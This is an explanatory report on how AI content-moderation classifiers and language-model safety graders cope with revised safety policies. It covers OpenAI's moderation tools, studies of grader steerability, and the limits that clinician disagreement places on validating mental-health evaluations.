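Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the items chosen by active learning and 0.03% of those chosen at random. At those rates, finding 100 examples would take about 15,000 labels with active learning and 330,000 with random sampling. The second figure is very uncertain, because it is based on only about two hateful threats in three rounds of 2,000 items.

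Active learning helps less with a new rule, because the scores that guide the search come from a classifier trained under the old one. OpenAI faced the extreme case at the start, when it could find few public examples of self-harm or graphic violence. It had GPT-3 write texts from templates and used them to train the annotators and the first version of the classifier. Synthetic text did not remove the need for human labels. The classifier performed worse when Markov and colleagues added a large batch of generated examples and labeled each one according to the prompt that produced it.

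The trained classifier's performance also depended heavily on whose definitions it had learned. Markov and colleagues compared it with Perspective, a classifier from Jigsaw. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.74 for violence and Perspective scored 0.52. On Jigsaw's toxic-comment data, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's classifier scored 0.93, although OpenAI had no category that closely matched "toxic". Markov and colleagues take this as evidence that training labels need to follow the same taxonomy the classifier will be used to apply.

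OpenAI still offers a classifier of this type and still adds categories by training a new model. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a new classifier based on GPT-4o and two new categories, one for advice on violent wrongdoing and one for advice on nonviolent wrongdoing. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the same version almost two years later, now with 13 categories.

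Developers who set their own cut-offs on the classifier's scores may also have to adjust them over time. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had calibrated the scores to be more consistent across future versions, but in November 2026 it warned in its developer documentation that custom policies based on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

### Revising the policy until GPT-4 gave the expected labels

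OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) set out a different procedure. GPT-4 received the policy in its prompt, so OpenAI could change the rules without retraining anything. The work went into testing and rewriting the text:

1. Policy experts wrote a policy, chose a small number of examples and labelled them. OpenAI called these examples a golden set.
2. GPT-4 labelled the same examples from the policy text, without access to the experts' labels.
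3. The experts examined the disagreements and asked GPT-4 to explain its labels. Where the explanation pointed to an ambiguity, they clarified the policy.
4. They repeated the labelling and the revision until they were satisfied with the policy.

OpenAI said this cut the policy development cycle from months to hours. It gave no agreement threshold for stopping, so the experts judged when they were "satisfied". For high volumes of content, it suggested using GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model. That model would again have the policy fixed in its weights, so a revision would require retraining, although GPT-4 could supply the labels instead of human annotators.

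OpenAI also expected GPT-4 to label more consistently than people, who interpret rules differently and take time to absorb changes. But consistent labels can still be wrong. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, GPT-4 performed about as well as lightly trained moderators in OpenAI's results, but well-trained moderators did better in every area tested, often by a small margin.

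Rewriting a policy until a grader agrees with the experts can change what the policy means. Suppose a policy forbids instructions for entering a building without permission, and a response tells a locked-out tenant how to open her own front door with a plastic card. The experts pass the response and GPT-4 flags it. The experts could add that people have permission to enter their own homes, which is what they meant all along, or that a response is compliant whenever the user claims to live there. The second rule might be easier for GPT-4 to apply, but it would also permit helping a burglar who tells an obvious lie.

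Both versions produce the expected label for the tenant, so testing on the golden set doesn't show the difference between them. A developer could find it by having two groups of reviewers who took no part in the rewriting label fresh responses, one group using the old wording and the other using the new. If the groups disagree more than two groups using the same wording would, the rewrite has changed the policy.

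Such a change may be an improvement, since the experts may discover that they never agreed on what "permission" meant, and the same phrase would have confused human reviewers. But it is still a policy change, and everyone involved may think of it as fixing a prompt and forget to recheck the old labels.

The loop also makes the golden set unsuitable as a final test. Several rounds of rewriting to remove disagreements on the same few examples almost guarantee high agreement on them. Only examples that nobody consulted during the rewriting can show whether the new wording works more widely.

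### Models trained to apply a supplied policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of text-only models that anyone can download. A developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the models follow an approach OpenAI developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it for matching the judgments of human experts. The training therefore still used expert labels, but to teach the general skill of applying a policy.

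That training seems to have helped. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the new models with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 Thinking (a general model) and the open models OpenAI built them from. The first test gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expert labels under all of them. The other two used ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot, and the dataset that OpenAI published with the 2022 classifier.

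| | Several policies, all correct | 2022 dataset (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% accuracy counts a response as correct only if the grader reaches the right verdict under every policy, so its accuracy under each policy may be higher. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. If there were five and errors were independent, a grader that was right about 86% of the time under each policy would get all five right 46% of the time. With ten policies, it would need to be right about 93% of the time under each. A developer that needs every verdict on a response to be correct would still get that less than half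 the time. The score also does not separate missed violations from false alarms.

OpenAI's rules had changed since the 2022 dataset was labelled, and the company says it adapted one of its current policies to account for this. Presumably it edited the policy text so that the old labels would still be correct. A classifier trained on current labels has no policy text to edit, so a fair test would have required relabelling the affected examples. The result is evidence that the models can apply policies close to the ones behind the 2022 labels, but it doesn't test whether their verdicts change correctly when a policy changes.

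OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and may be worth the effort for more complex risks. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the open-source safety organisation ROOST, gives a lower figure of thousands of examples. Neither document gives results from a direct comparison, so the size of the advantage is unclear. OpenAI recommends the policy-reading models when a harm is new or changing, the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, there are too few examples to train one, or good, explainable labels matter more than speed.

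Another drawback is that safety reasoning uses a lot of computing power, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small classifiers to find relevant content and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. If a revised policy covers material that the small classifiers were not trained to find, Safety Reasoner never receives it, however clear the new text is. A release evaluation with a few thousand responses can avoid this problem by sending all of them to the larger grader.

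### Fitting a policy into a prompt

Following the user guide's advice can again change a policy's meaning. The guide says the models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words), but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 works best. It advises condensing longer policies and avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually". Policies written for people often use those words to leave room for judgment, and deleting them can turn a tendency into a strict rule. The guide also suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person, which would preserve some room for judgment.

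A developer that condenses its policy must maintain two versions. If reviewers use the long version and the grader uses the short one, revising either can create disagreement that looks like a grader error. The developer could measure how much of the disagreement comes from differences in wording by having reviewers label a sample using the short version.

Revising one policy can also affect verdicts under another. The guide reports that adding policies to the same prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. A developer that adds a gambling policy to a prompt should therefore also re-grade its anchor set for self-harm, even though the self-harm policy has not changed.

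The guide recommends testing a revised policy on existing content before adopting it. A developer can grade the same stored responses under both the old and new policies, then send every response whose verdict changed to human reviewers. This finds many of the affected responses with little effort. It fails when the grader doesn't apply the revision, because then no verdicts change, as in the translation example, where the unchanged verdicts were the errors. Reviewers therefore also need to look for affected responses without the grader's help, for instance by searching for translation requests.

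The model's explanation cannot reliably replace this check. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the developer's policy. The explanation may cite the new clause even when the verdict is wrong.

The downloaded weights of gpt-oss-safeguard stay the same until the developer replaces them, so a provider cannot change the grader partway through a comparison between two policies.

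### New rules in 2026

In 2024, OpenAI released new categories with a new classifier, but it has since published new rules as text alone. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides policies on six subjects, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them to their own products. The announcement includes no accuracy figures.

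OpenAI still builds dedicated classifiers. In November 2026, its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* introduced a new classifier for detecting abuse images. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports OpenAI's early internal finding that the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as the existing system. A specialised classifier makes sense for a task where the definition is fairly stable and errors are serious. But gpt-oss-safeguard cannot process images, so the choice may be weak evidence of which design OpenAI prefers for text.

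### The cost of a revision under each design

| | 2022 classifier | GPT-4 procedure (2023) | gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the policy is | In the training labels | In the prompt | In the prompt |
| Putting a revision into effect | Re-label affected examples, find new ones and retrain | Edit the text and compare GPT-4's labels with a small expert-labelled set | Edit the text |
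| Time | No figure for this classifier; OpenAI put the traditional policy cycle at months | Hours, according to OpenAI | Less than retraining a classifier, according to OpenAI's account of Safety Reasoner |
| Parts that may still need retraining | The classifier | Any smaller model trained on GPT-4's labels | Any small classifier that selects content for it |
| Checking the revision | New human labels on affected responses | The same | The same |

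The last row shows a limit on how much time a developer can save. Measuring a grader's sensitivity to a new clause takes the same number of labelled violations whether the developer spent months retraining the grader or a minute editing a prompt, and a small golden set is unlikely to contain enough of them for one clause. When the edit is quick, the human check becomes the slow step, and a developer in a hurry can skip it without anything looking wrong in the grader's output.

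## Do language-model graders follow a rewritten safety policy?

The risk of skipping the human check depends on how reliably graders apply new policy text. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, by Alloula, Licini and colleagues at Oxford and the AI company Cohere, tested this in 13 language models. On one dataset, the models changed an average of 5% of their verdicts after a policy change, when more than 15% should have changed.

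### The experiment

Alloula and colleagues define two properties. Context-sensitivity is the share of verdicts that change when the grader gets extra information about a prompt and the policy stays the same. (This is unrelated to sensitivity in the statistical sense.) Steerability is the flip rate from the translation example, in which only the policy changes:

$$\text{steerability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i \mid s') \neq f(x_i \mid s)\}$$

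Here *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *s*) is the grader's verdict on prompt *x*<sub>i</sub> under policy *s*, and *s*′ is the new policy. The term in braces is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. A grader that chose its verdicts by coin toss would score about 50%, so a high value isn't good in itself. Alloula and colleagues therefore compare the score with the share of prompts whose correct label changed, and also measure accuracy under the new policy.

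Their base policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Neutral information about these subjects is "low severity" and safe, and high-severity content is unsafe. Annotators recorded the subject and severity of each item separately, so the researchers could work out the correct labels under three altered policies without new annotation:

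- Variant A makes any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe.
- Variant B makes any mention of the five subjects unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources.
- An absurd policy makes any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe.

The main datasets were 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and 194 English prompts that refer to slang or events from after July 2024. A third set came from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests and models' responses to them. Ten graders were general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three were safety models, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reads a policy. The prompt called for a verdict without an explanation.

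The 5% figure comes from the multilingual prompts under variants A and B, where accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. Removing the base policy from the prompt changed accuracy by at most about two points. A grader can therefore agree well with human labels under a conventional policy without using the policy text.

The graders had much less trouble with the ball sports policy. Most were more than 95% accurate on a purpose-built set of 240 items, although two of the safety models, Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron, did much worse. Alloula and colleagues then applied the same policy to the multilingual prompts, all of which were safe under it. Most graders labeled these correctly too, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model, got 15 to 45% wrong.

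In another test, Alloula and colleagues kept the policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" and left out any mention of safety. Graders then changed more than twice as many verdicts under variants A and B. The researchers conclude that the graders understand the content and can follow instructions, but largely apply the boundary they learned in training when asked about safety. A developer that writes its own policy may therefore end up measuring compliance with the norms of the company that trained the grader.

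New facts were easier to convey than new standards. Explaining unfamiliar slang or events raised the F1 score on the English prompts by 0.06 on average, and irrelevant explanations did little harm. Explanations did not consistently help on the multilingual prompts, probably because most of the models already knew the local terms.

Graders differed a good deal in steerability. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Graders that adapted well to variant A also tended to adapt well to variant B, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65, so testing a grader on one revision gives some idea of how it will handle the next. Steerability did not correlate significantly with accuracy, so a developer that picks the grader with the highest agreement may still get one that doesn't adapt to revisions.

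### How strong is the evidence for a learned boundary?

The accuracy figures are more mixed than you would expect from the 5%. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 50% at chance level. SORRY-Bench has its own variants, described below.

| | Base policy | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, prompts only | 67.2% | 57.5% | 54.1% |
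| Multilingual, with responses | 72.6% | 68.9% | 68.4% |
| New slang and events, prompts only | 66.4% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| New slang and events, with responses | 65.7% | 66.8% | 62.1% |
| SORRY-Bench, with responses | 78.2% | 80.2% | 73.2% |

The largest losses occurred on prompts alone. A release evaluation grades responses, and when responses were included, the loss was at most about five points. The graders weren't especially accurate under the base policy either, so a developer would have had reason to distrust them before any revision.

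The category test is the best evidence that the word "safety" makes graders less likely to follow a rewritten policy, but the extra verdict changes under neutral labels weren't always correct. Neutral labels raised balanced accuracy under the altered policies in eight of ten comparisons. In one of the other two, variant B on the multilingual data with responses, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing.

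The two prompts also differ in more than the word "safe". Under the safety prompt, the grader has to decide how severe the content is and then apply the rule that high severity means unsafe. The neutral prompt gives the outcome for each subject directly. A safety policy that also stated each outcome directly might reduce the difference in results.

Graders also fail to follow new instructions on subjects other than safety. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criteria for 1,000 health conversations, which should have reversed every verdict, but only 16.8% reversed in the tests with Gemma and 32.2% in those with Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites. But reversed criteria often require the grader to reward bad answers, and training may have fixed its standard for good answers as firmly as its standard for safe ones.

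Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found much larger changes. They gave five graders a strict and a lenient version of one policy and had them judge 200 records of AI agents at work. The strict version treats sharing user data as unsafe unless the user authorised that exact recipient. The lenient version treats it as unsafe only if there is significant harm or clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, with the other three graders in between. All but one of the changes were from unsafe to safe, as expected.

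These graders clearly responded to the policy, but their instructions were easier to follow than Alloula and colleagues' variant A, which loosened the rules on one subject and tightened them on another. The strict version told graders to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient version told them to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. A grader can follow either instruction by becoming more or less cautious overall, without working out what each clause permits.

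Changes in the right direction can also be wrong. Weng and colleagues used a dataset in which people had labelled each record under both a strict and a lenient standard, and chose a sample in which the two labels differed for half the records. If the 200 records had the same mix and those labels carried over to the new policies, about half the verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek would then have changed at least a fifth of all verdicts needlessly, and Claude Haiku would have failed to change at least 18% of all verdicts when it should have.

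Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning can still change a grader's verdicts. Weng and colleagues moved exceptions to the front of the policy, and three human annotators confirmed that the rewritten versions were equivalent. In three of the four smaller models, the rewrite changed 6.4 to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the study, changed no more verdicts after the rewrite than on a rerun.

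Reruns alone changed 0.7 to 6.8% of verdicts, depending on the model. The 5% average change in Alloula and colleagues' experiment could therefore include a fair amount of noise, and the graders' real response to the new policies would then be even weaker.

### Realistic revisions, stricter and looser

Variants A and B are broader than most real revisions. Few developers would forbid every neutral mention of violence or declare all self-harm content safe. A more typical change is an exemption for translations. A narrow exemption like this conflicts less with what a grader learned in training, but it is also easier to overlook in a long policy, so the experiment could overstate or understate how much trouble graders have with real revisions.

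*LPG* (2026) tested a policy change closer to an exemption. It took content that violated a policy and deleted only the rule that the content broke, which made the content compliant. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised safety model, did so in 36%. Both results are far better than the one in 12 in the invented translation example, but a grader that misses a third of the affected items is still a poor basis for a release decision.

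When *LPG* removed the whole policy, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points, whereas Alloula and colleagues saw almost no loss. The graders in *LPG* were evidently using the written rules, perhaps because those rules were harder to predict from ordinary safety training.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests image graders on 28 policies built around settings such as social media, children's products, journalism and medical education. A medical policy might permit an educational picture containing nudity that a family policy would forbid. The main measure, the paired score, gives credit only if the grader judges the same image correctly under both a policy that permits it and one that forbids it. A grader that never changed its verdict would score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score about 25%.

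The best general model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 50.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8%, which is below chance because it often gave the same verdict under both policies. The problem therefore persisted with realistic policies. However, the task may be harder than applying a typical revision, because each prompt contained seven policies. The labels also came from fixed rules applied to image descriptions by AI models, and human reviewers matched them only 88 to 90% of the time.

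Neither stricter nor looser revisions are clearly harder for graders to follow. Both SORRY-Bench variants were looser, since each exempted two of the four kinds of request in the base policy. Graders became slightly more accurate when the policy exempted inappropriate topics and unqualified advice, but their balanced accuracy fell by five points when it exempted help with crimes and unqualified advice. This suggests that how far a revision departs from ordinary safety norms may matter more than whether it is stricter or looser. On the multilingual prompts, graders did somewhat worse with variant B, which was entirely stricter, than with variant A, which was mixed, but variant B's results also varied far more between runs.

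### Do stronger models, examples or fine-tuning help?

Larger models do better, but still not well enough. In Song and colleagues' test, the Qwen2.5-VL family's paired score rose from 4.8% at 7 billion parameters to 27.4% at 72 billion. GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that newer models also change their judgments less in response to harmless rewording.

Letting the grader reason before it answers may help too. In *LPG*, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's share of correct changes from 64% to 82%, and in Song and colleagues' test it raised a larger Qwen model's paired score from 18.6% to 29.8%. Alloula and colleagues' graders had to answer without an explanation, so a grader that can reason first may do better than the 5% figure.

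Adding examples to the policy helps only if they give the grader new information. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used a panel of five graders to find the unclear parts of a rubric, then clarified them and attached examples. The graders then agreed more with one another but no more with humans. All the examples were items on which the five graders had already been unanimous, so they showed only judgments the graders already made. After a policy revision, the useful examples are items that people have labelled under the new policy and that the grader still gets wrong.

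Fine-tuning produced the largest gains. Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of prompts that contained the same image, one with a policy permitting it and one with a policy forbidding it. The training penalised the model unless it rated the image clearly more likely to be a violation under the policy that forbade it. The model's paired score was 72.1%. Without the penalty, its average F1 score fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, so extra training data alone did not explain the gain. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) had used reinforcement learning to make a model's verdicts depend on the policy text, but that model scored only 4.0% in Song and colleagues' test.

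A fine-tuned grader's performance on policies absent from its training data better indicates how it will handle the next revision. On those policies, Song and colleagues' model still had a paired score of 70.4%, but its overall accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 86.3% on familiar policies. Fine-tuning had made the model much better at changing its verdict between policies, but Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate on the unfamiliar ones, at 78.3%, without any special training.

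In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to text. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on contradictory policies, from very permissive to very strict, with the same content labelled differently under each. The model therefore had to apply the supplied policy and could not rely on memorising what usually counts as hate speech. On policy variations and content held back from training, its F1 scores were 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment, compared with 87% and 30% for GPT-4o.

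The method needs policies so clear that independent readers almost always reach the same verdict. Chakrabarti and colleagues also left out rules that depend on a writer's intentions or on whether a claim is true, so the results may not extend to the many safety policies that contain such rules. The held-out policies were variations within the same seven subjects, so a revision that adds a new subject would be a harder test.

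### What a validation set needs after a revision

A grader can pass a general validation set and still misjudge the cases a revision affects. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rubric edits that pass standard validation can lower accuracy on the target material by up to 27.9%. Such losses barely change overall agreement when few labels change, as in the translation example.

After a revision, a developer therefore needs three groups of items, with human labels under the new policy and a separate result for each group:

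- **Items whose correct label changed**, such as the translations. These show whether the grader has adopted the revision at all. The developer can grade them under both policies and count an item as correct only if both verdicts are right, as Song and colleagues do.
- **Items near the new boundary**. One might be a translation to which the model has added instructions of its own, and another a request that claims to want a translation but supplies no text. These show whether the grader applies the exemption too widely or too narrowly.
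- **Items that should be unaffected**, including clear violations and clearly compliant responses for every other clause. These show whether the new wording has disturbed verdicts it should have left alone. The developer should first run the old prompt twice to find out how many verdicts change by chance.

*RubricWorld* (2026) applies a similar principle to essay-style scoring. It accepts a rubric edit only after testing it on held-out answers, and it limits new errors separately at each boundary between scores, because in a single accuracy figure, corrections at one boundary can offset new errors at another. A safety developer could similarly set a limit for each policy clause.

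The sample sizes calculated earlier for sensitivity apply to each group. Reviewers should choose and label the items without seeing the grader's verdicts. Once the developer has used these items to repair the prompt, it needs fresh ones, as with OpenAI's golden set.

By design, a set built this way contains far more affected items than ordinary traffic, so the developer still needs a random sample, or suitable weights, to estimate the model's overall violation rate.

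## When human experts disagree: OpenAI's mental-health evaluations

Human labels under the new policy are harder to obtain when the best-qualified reviewers disagree. OpenAI had this problem in 2025, when it expanded its rules on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress. Clinicians rating the same responses agreed only 71 to 77% of the time.

### New rules and new test sets

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the change. The company already had rules on suicide and self-harm. It now also stated explicitly that the model should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, respond safely to signs of delusion or mania, and notice indirect signs of suicide risk. Staff wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, called taxonomies, and used them to train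 the model and measure its progress.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI. Some wrote ideal responses to difficult prompts, some rated the safety of responses from different models, and others analysed responses or gave general advice. Far fewer people therefore rated any one response, and OpenAI does not say how many.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to that model's safety report, introduces two test sets for the new rules, one for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and one for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A language-model grader checks whether each response contains anything the relevant policy disallows. The metric, not_unsafe, is the share of responses that pass, so it is a compliance score like the one in the translation example.

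| not_unsafe | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI ran the August model on the new sets retrospectively, so both scores in each row come from the same test. But it built the sets around conversations that its existing models handled badly. A new model with equally many but different weaknesses would score higher on them. Choosing conversations this way could therefore account for some of the increase, and the scores alone do not show how much.

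### Three estimates of the improvement

OpenAI also estimated the change in real ChatGPT traffic and asked clinicians to compare the new model with an older one. The table shows how much undesired responses fell on each measure. The reductions in the grader column follow from OpenAI's published compliance scores.

| | Grader, difficult conversations | Estimate from real traffic | Clinicians, difficult conversations |
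|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | August GPT-5 | August GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| Mental health | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | about 80% | 42% |

OpenAI's headline claim of a 65 to 80% reduction comes from the traffic estimates. These estimates make it unlikely that selection explains the whole improvement, but false positives can outnumber real cases when the cases are rare. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in only about 0.01% of messages. If a detector found 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones in a million messages. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate false positives, and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones as its tools change.

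The clinicians saw the smallest improvement, but this does not prove that the grader was too lenient. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, which may have handled these conversations better than the August model did. They may also have applied standards that the taxonomies leave out. OpenAI used the taxonomies in training, so the model had more opportunity to learn their rules than any unwritten standards the clinicians applied.

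Running the grader on the roughly 1,800 responses that the clinicians rated would show directly how often it agrees with them. Neither document reports that figure.

### What 71 to 77% agreement means

Some of the agreement among the clinicians would have arisen by chance. If they called half of the responses undesirable, 71 to 77% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they called only a fifth undesirable, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair but does not report what share of responses the clinicians called undesirable. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), the grader agreed with two experts on 78 to 87% of counselling dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

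Disagreement also limits how accurate a developer can show a grader to be. Suppose every response has a correct label, and each clinician finds it with probability *r*, independently of the others. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = r^2 + (1-r)^2$$

For agreement of 75%, *r* is about 0.85, so a perfect grader would match one clinician's labels only about 85% of the time. A grader that matched them 95% of the time would have to be repeating some of the clinician's mistakes. *TamilEOT* (2026) applies this reasoning to its own Tamil speech dataset. It estimates that the labels are 97.1% accurate, so it would treat a score much above that as agreement with labelling errors.

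Such a ceiling depends on the assumptions behind it. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reports that an informal human ceiling changes substantially depending on how it is estimated.

If the clinicians' errors are independent, using the majority label of three clinicians raises the ceiling from 85% to 94%. But clinicians would also agree 75% of the time if they were unanimous on half of the responses and evenly split on the other half. In that case no label is a mistake, and the majority label on a contested response depends on which clinicians are on the panel.

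A developer could tell these situations apart by having two separate panels of three clinicians label the same responses. The panels' majority labels would agree about 89% of the time if errors were independent, but only 75% of the time if clinicians were evenly split on half of the responses. A 60–40 split is easier to miss, because large panels will nearly always produce the same majority label even though two in five clinicians reject it.

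### Can calibration remove the disagreement?

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports large and consistent differences among three psychiatrists. They practised with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, then rated 360 responses from four language models on eight factors. Depending on the factor, only 9 to 30% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between responses. That measure understates agreement when most responses are of similar quality, and the ratings were typically only about half a point from their average on a five-point scale.

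The psychiatrists differed most over whether responses were clear enough about the limits of AI. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague accepted a response that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

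An average of 3 would represent neither view. Jafari and colleagues consider this disagreement a conflict of values that better measurement cannot resolve. A developer can still remove much of the disagreement from the labels by writing one of the two standards into the policy. The grader would then have a clear target, though clinicians could still disagree about whether it was the right one.

Some evidence suggests that a more specific rubric improves agreement. In *VERA-MH* (2026), practising clinicians reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 on the safety of simulated conversations, and language-model graders agreed with them at least as well. The researchers had narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed flow. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), raters also reached substantial agreement on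 responses to users with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria developed with clinicians. These raters were not domain experts, so they may have had fewer clinical convictions that conflicted with the criteria. Narrower questions can also leave out the judgments on which experts differ.

Agreement between humans can also change with the model. In Jafari and colleagues' study, GPT-5's responses caused considerably more disagreement about AI's limits than those of the other three models. A developer that uses human agreement as a reference point, as essay-scoring organisations do, would therefore need to remeasure it when the model changes.

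### Mistakes, ambiguous wording and differing values

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause, which a majority vote doesn't take into account. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues at Apple (2026) distinguish three causes in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. Annotators may misunderstand or misapply the task, and then they need better training and quality control. The policy's wording may allow several readings, and then someone has to clarify it. Or annotators may hold different values, and then the developer has to decide how to take those views into account.

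Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead inferred each annotator's rules from the labels. They used GPT-4o to draw up a list of 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition, and recorded which ones each text contained. They fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. The model treats a text as safe unless the text contains concepts, or combinations of concepts, that the annotator tends to label unsafe. Comparing two annotators' models shows which rules one annotator seems to follow and the other does not.

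The method worked reasonably well on five language models acting as annotators, predicting 71 to 83% of their labels on new texts. Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method identified the difference from the labels alone.

They then used a version adapted for conversations to analyse DICES, a public dataset in which 123 people labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations. Some annotators misapplied the instructions by marking a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, when their task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these cases to ambiguity in the policy, which did not clearly cover them.

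The researchers looked for differences in values by comparing demographic groups. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject. Millennials tended to label the response unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. For most groups, there were rules that picked out responses the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A grader trained on majority labels would not learn those objections.

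Changing the subject appears here as both an ambiguity and a difference in values, so the method alone does not sort disagreements by cause. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that it shows who disagrees about what, but not why, and that the line between ambiguity and values is often blurred. They have not yet tested whether using these comparisons to revise a policy improves agreement. A developer could test this by clarifying the wording and having the same annotators relabel the responses. Any disagreement that disappeared probably came from the wording, although some annotators might be following a rule they dislike.

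OpenAI's policy on delusions needs a similar clarification, so that reviewers know whether a response is acceptable if it avoids addressing the user's ungrounded belief. The policy requires the model not to affirm such beliefs, and a response that changes the subject meets that requirement. But in the response that OpenAI published as a good example, the model directly tells a frightened user that no outside force can insert thoughts into their mind.

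### Keeping the split in the labels

Reviewers sometimes disagree because they have to choose one answer when they find two reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose a framework that lets raters select every answer they consider reasonable. In a test with five commercial models grading toxic comments, the grader chosen by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for multiple reasonable answers.

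Guerdan and colleagues also treat the share of raters needed to establish a violation as a policy decision. A response that four out of ten clinicians call undesirable passes under majority rule but fails at a 30% cut-off. A developer might prefer the lower cut-off for suicide, where missing a harmful response could lead to a death. If the developer keeps each clinician's labels, it can report compliance at both cut-offs and change the cut-off later without asking the clinicians to rate everything again.

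### Reviewers who change their criteria

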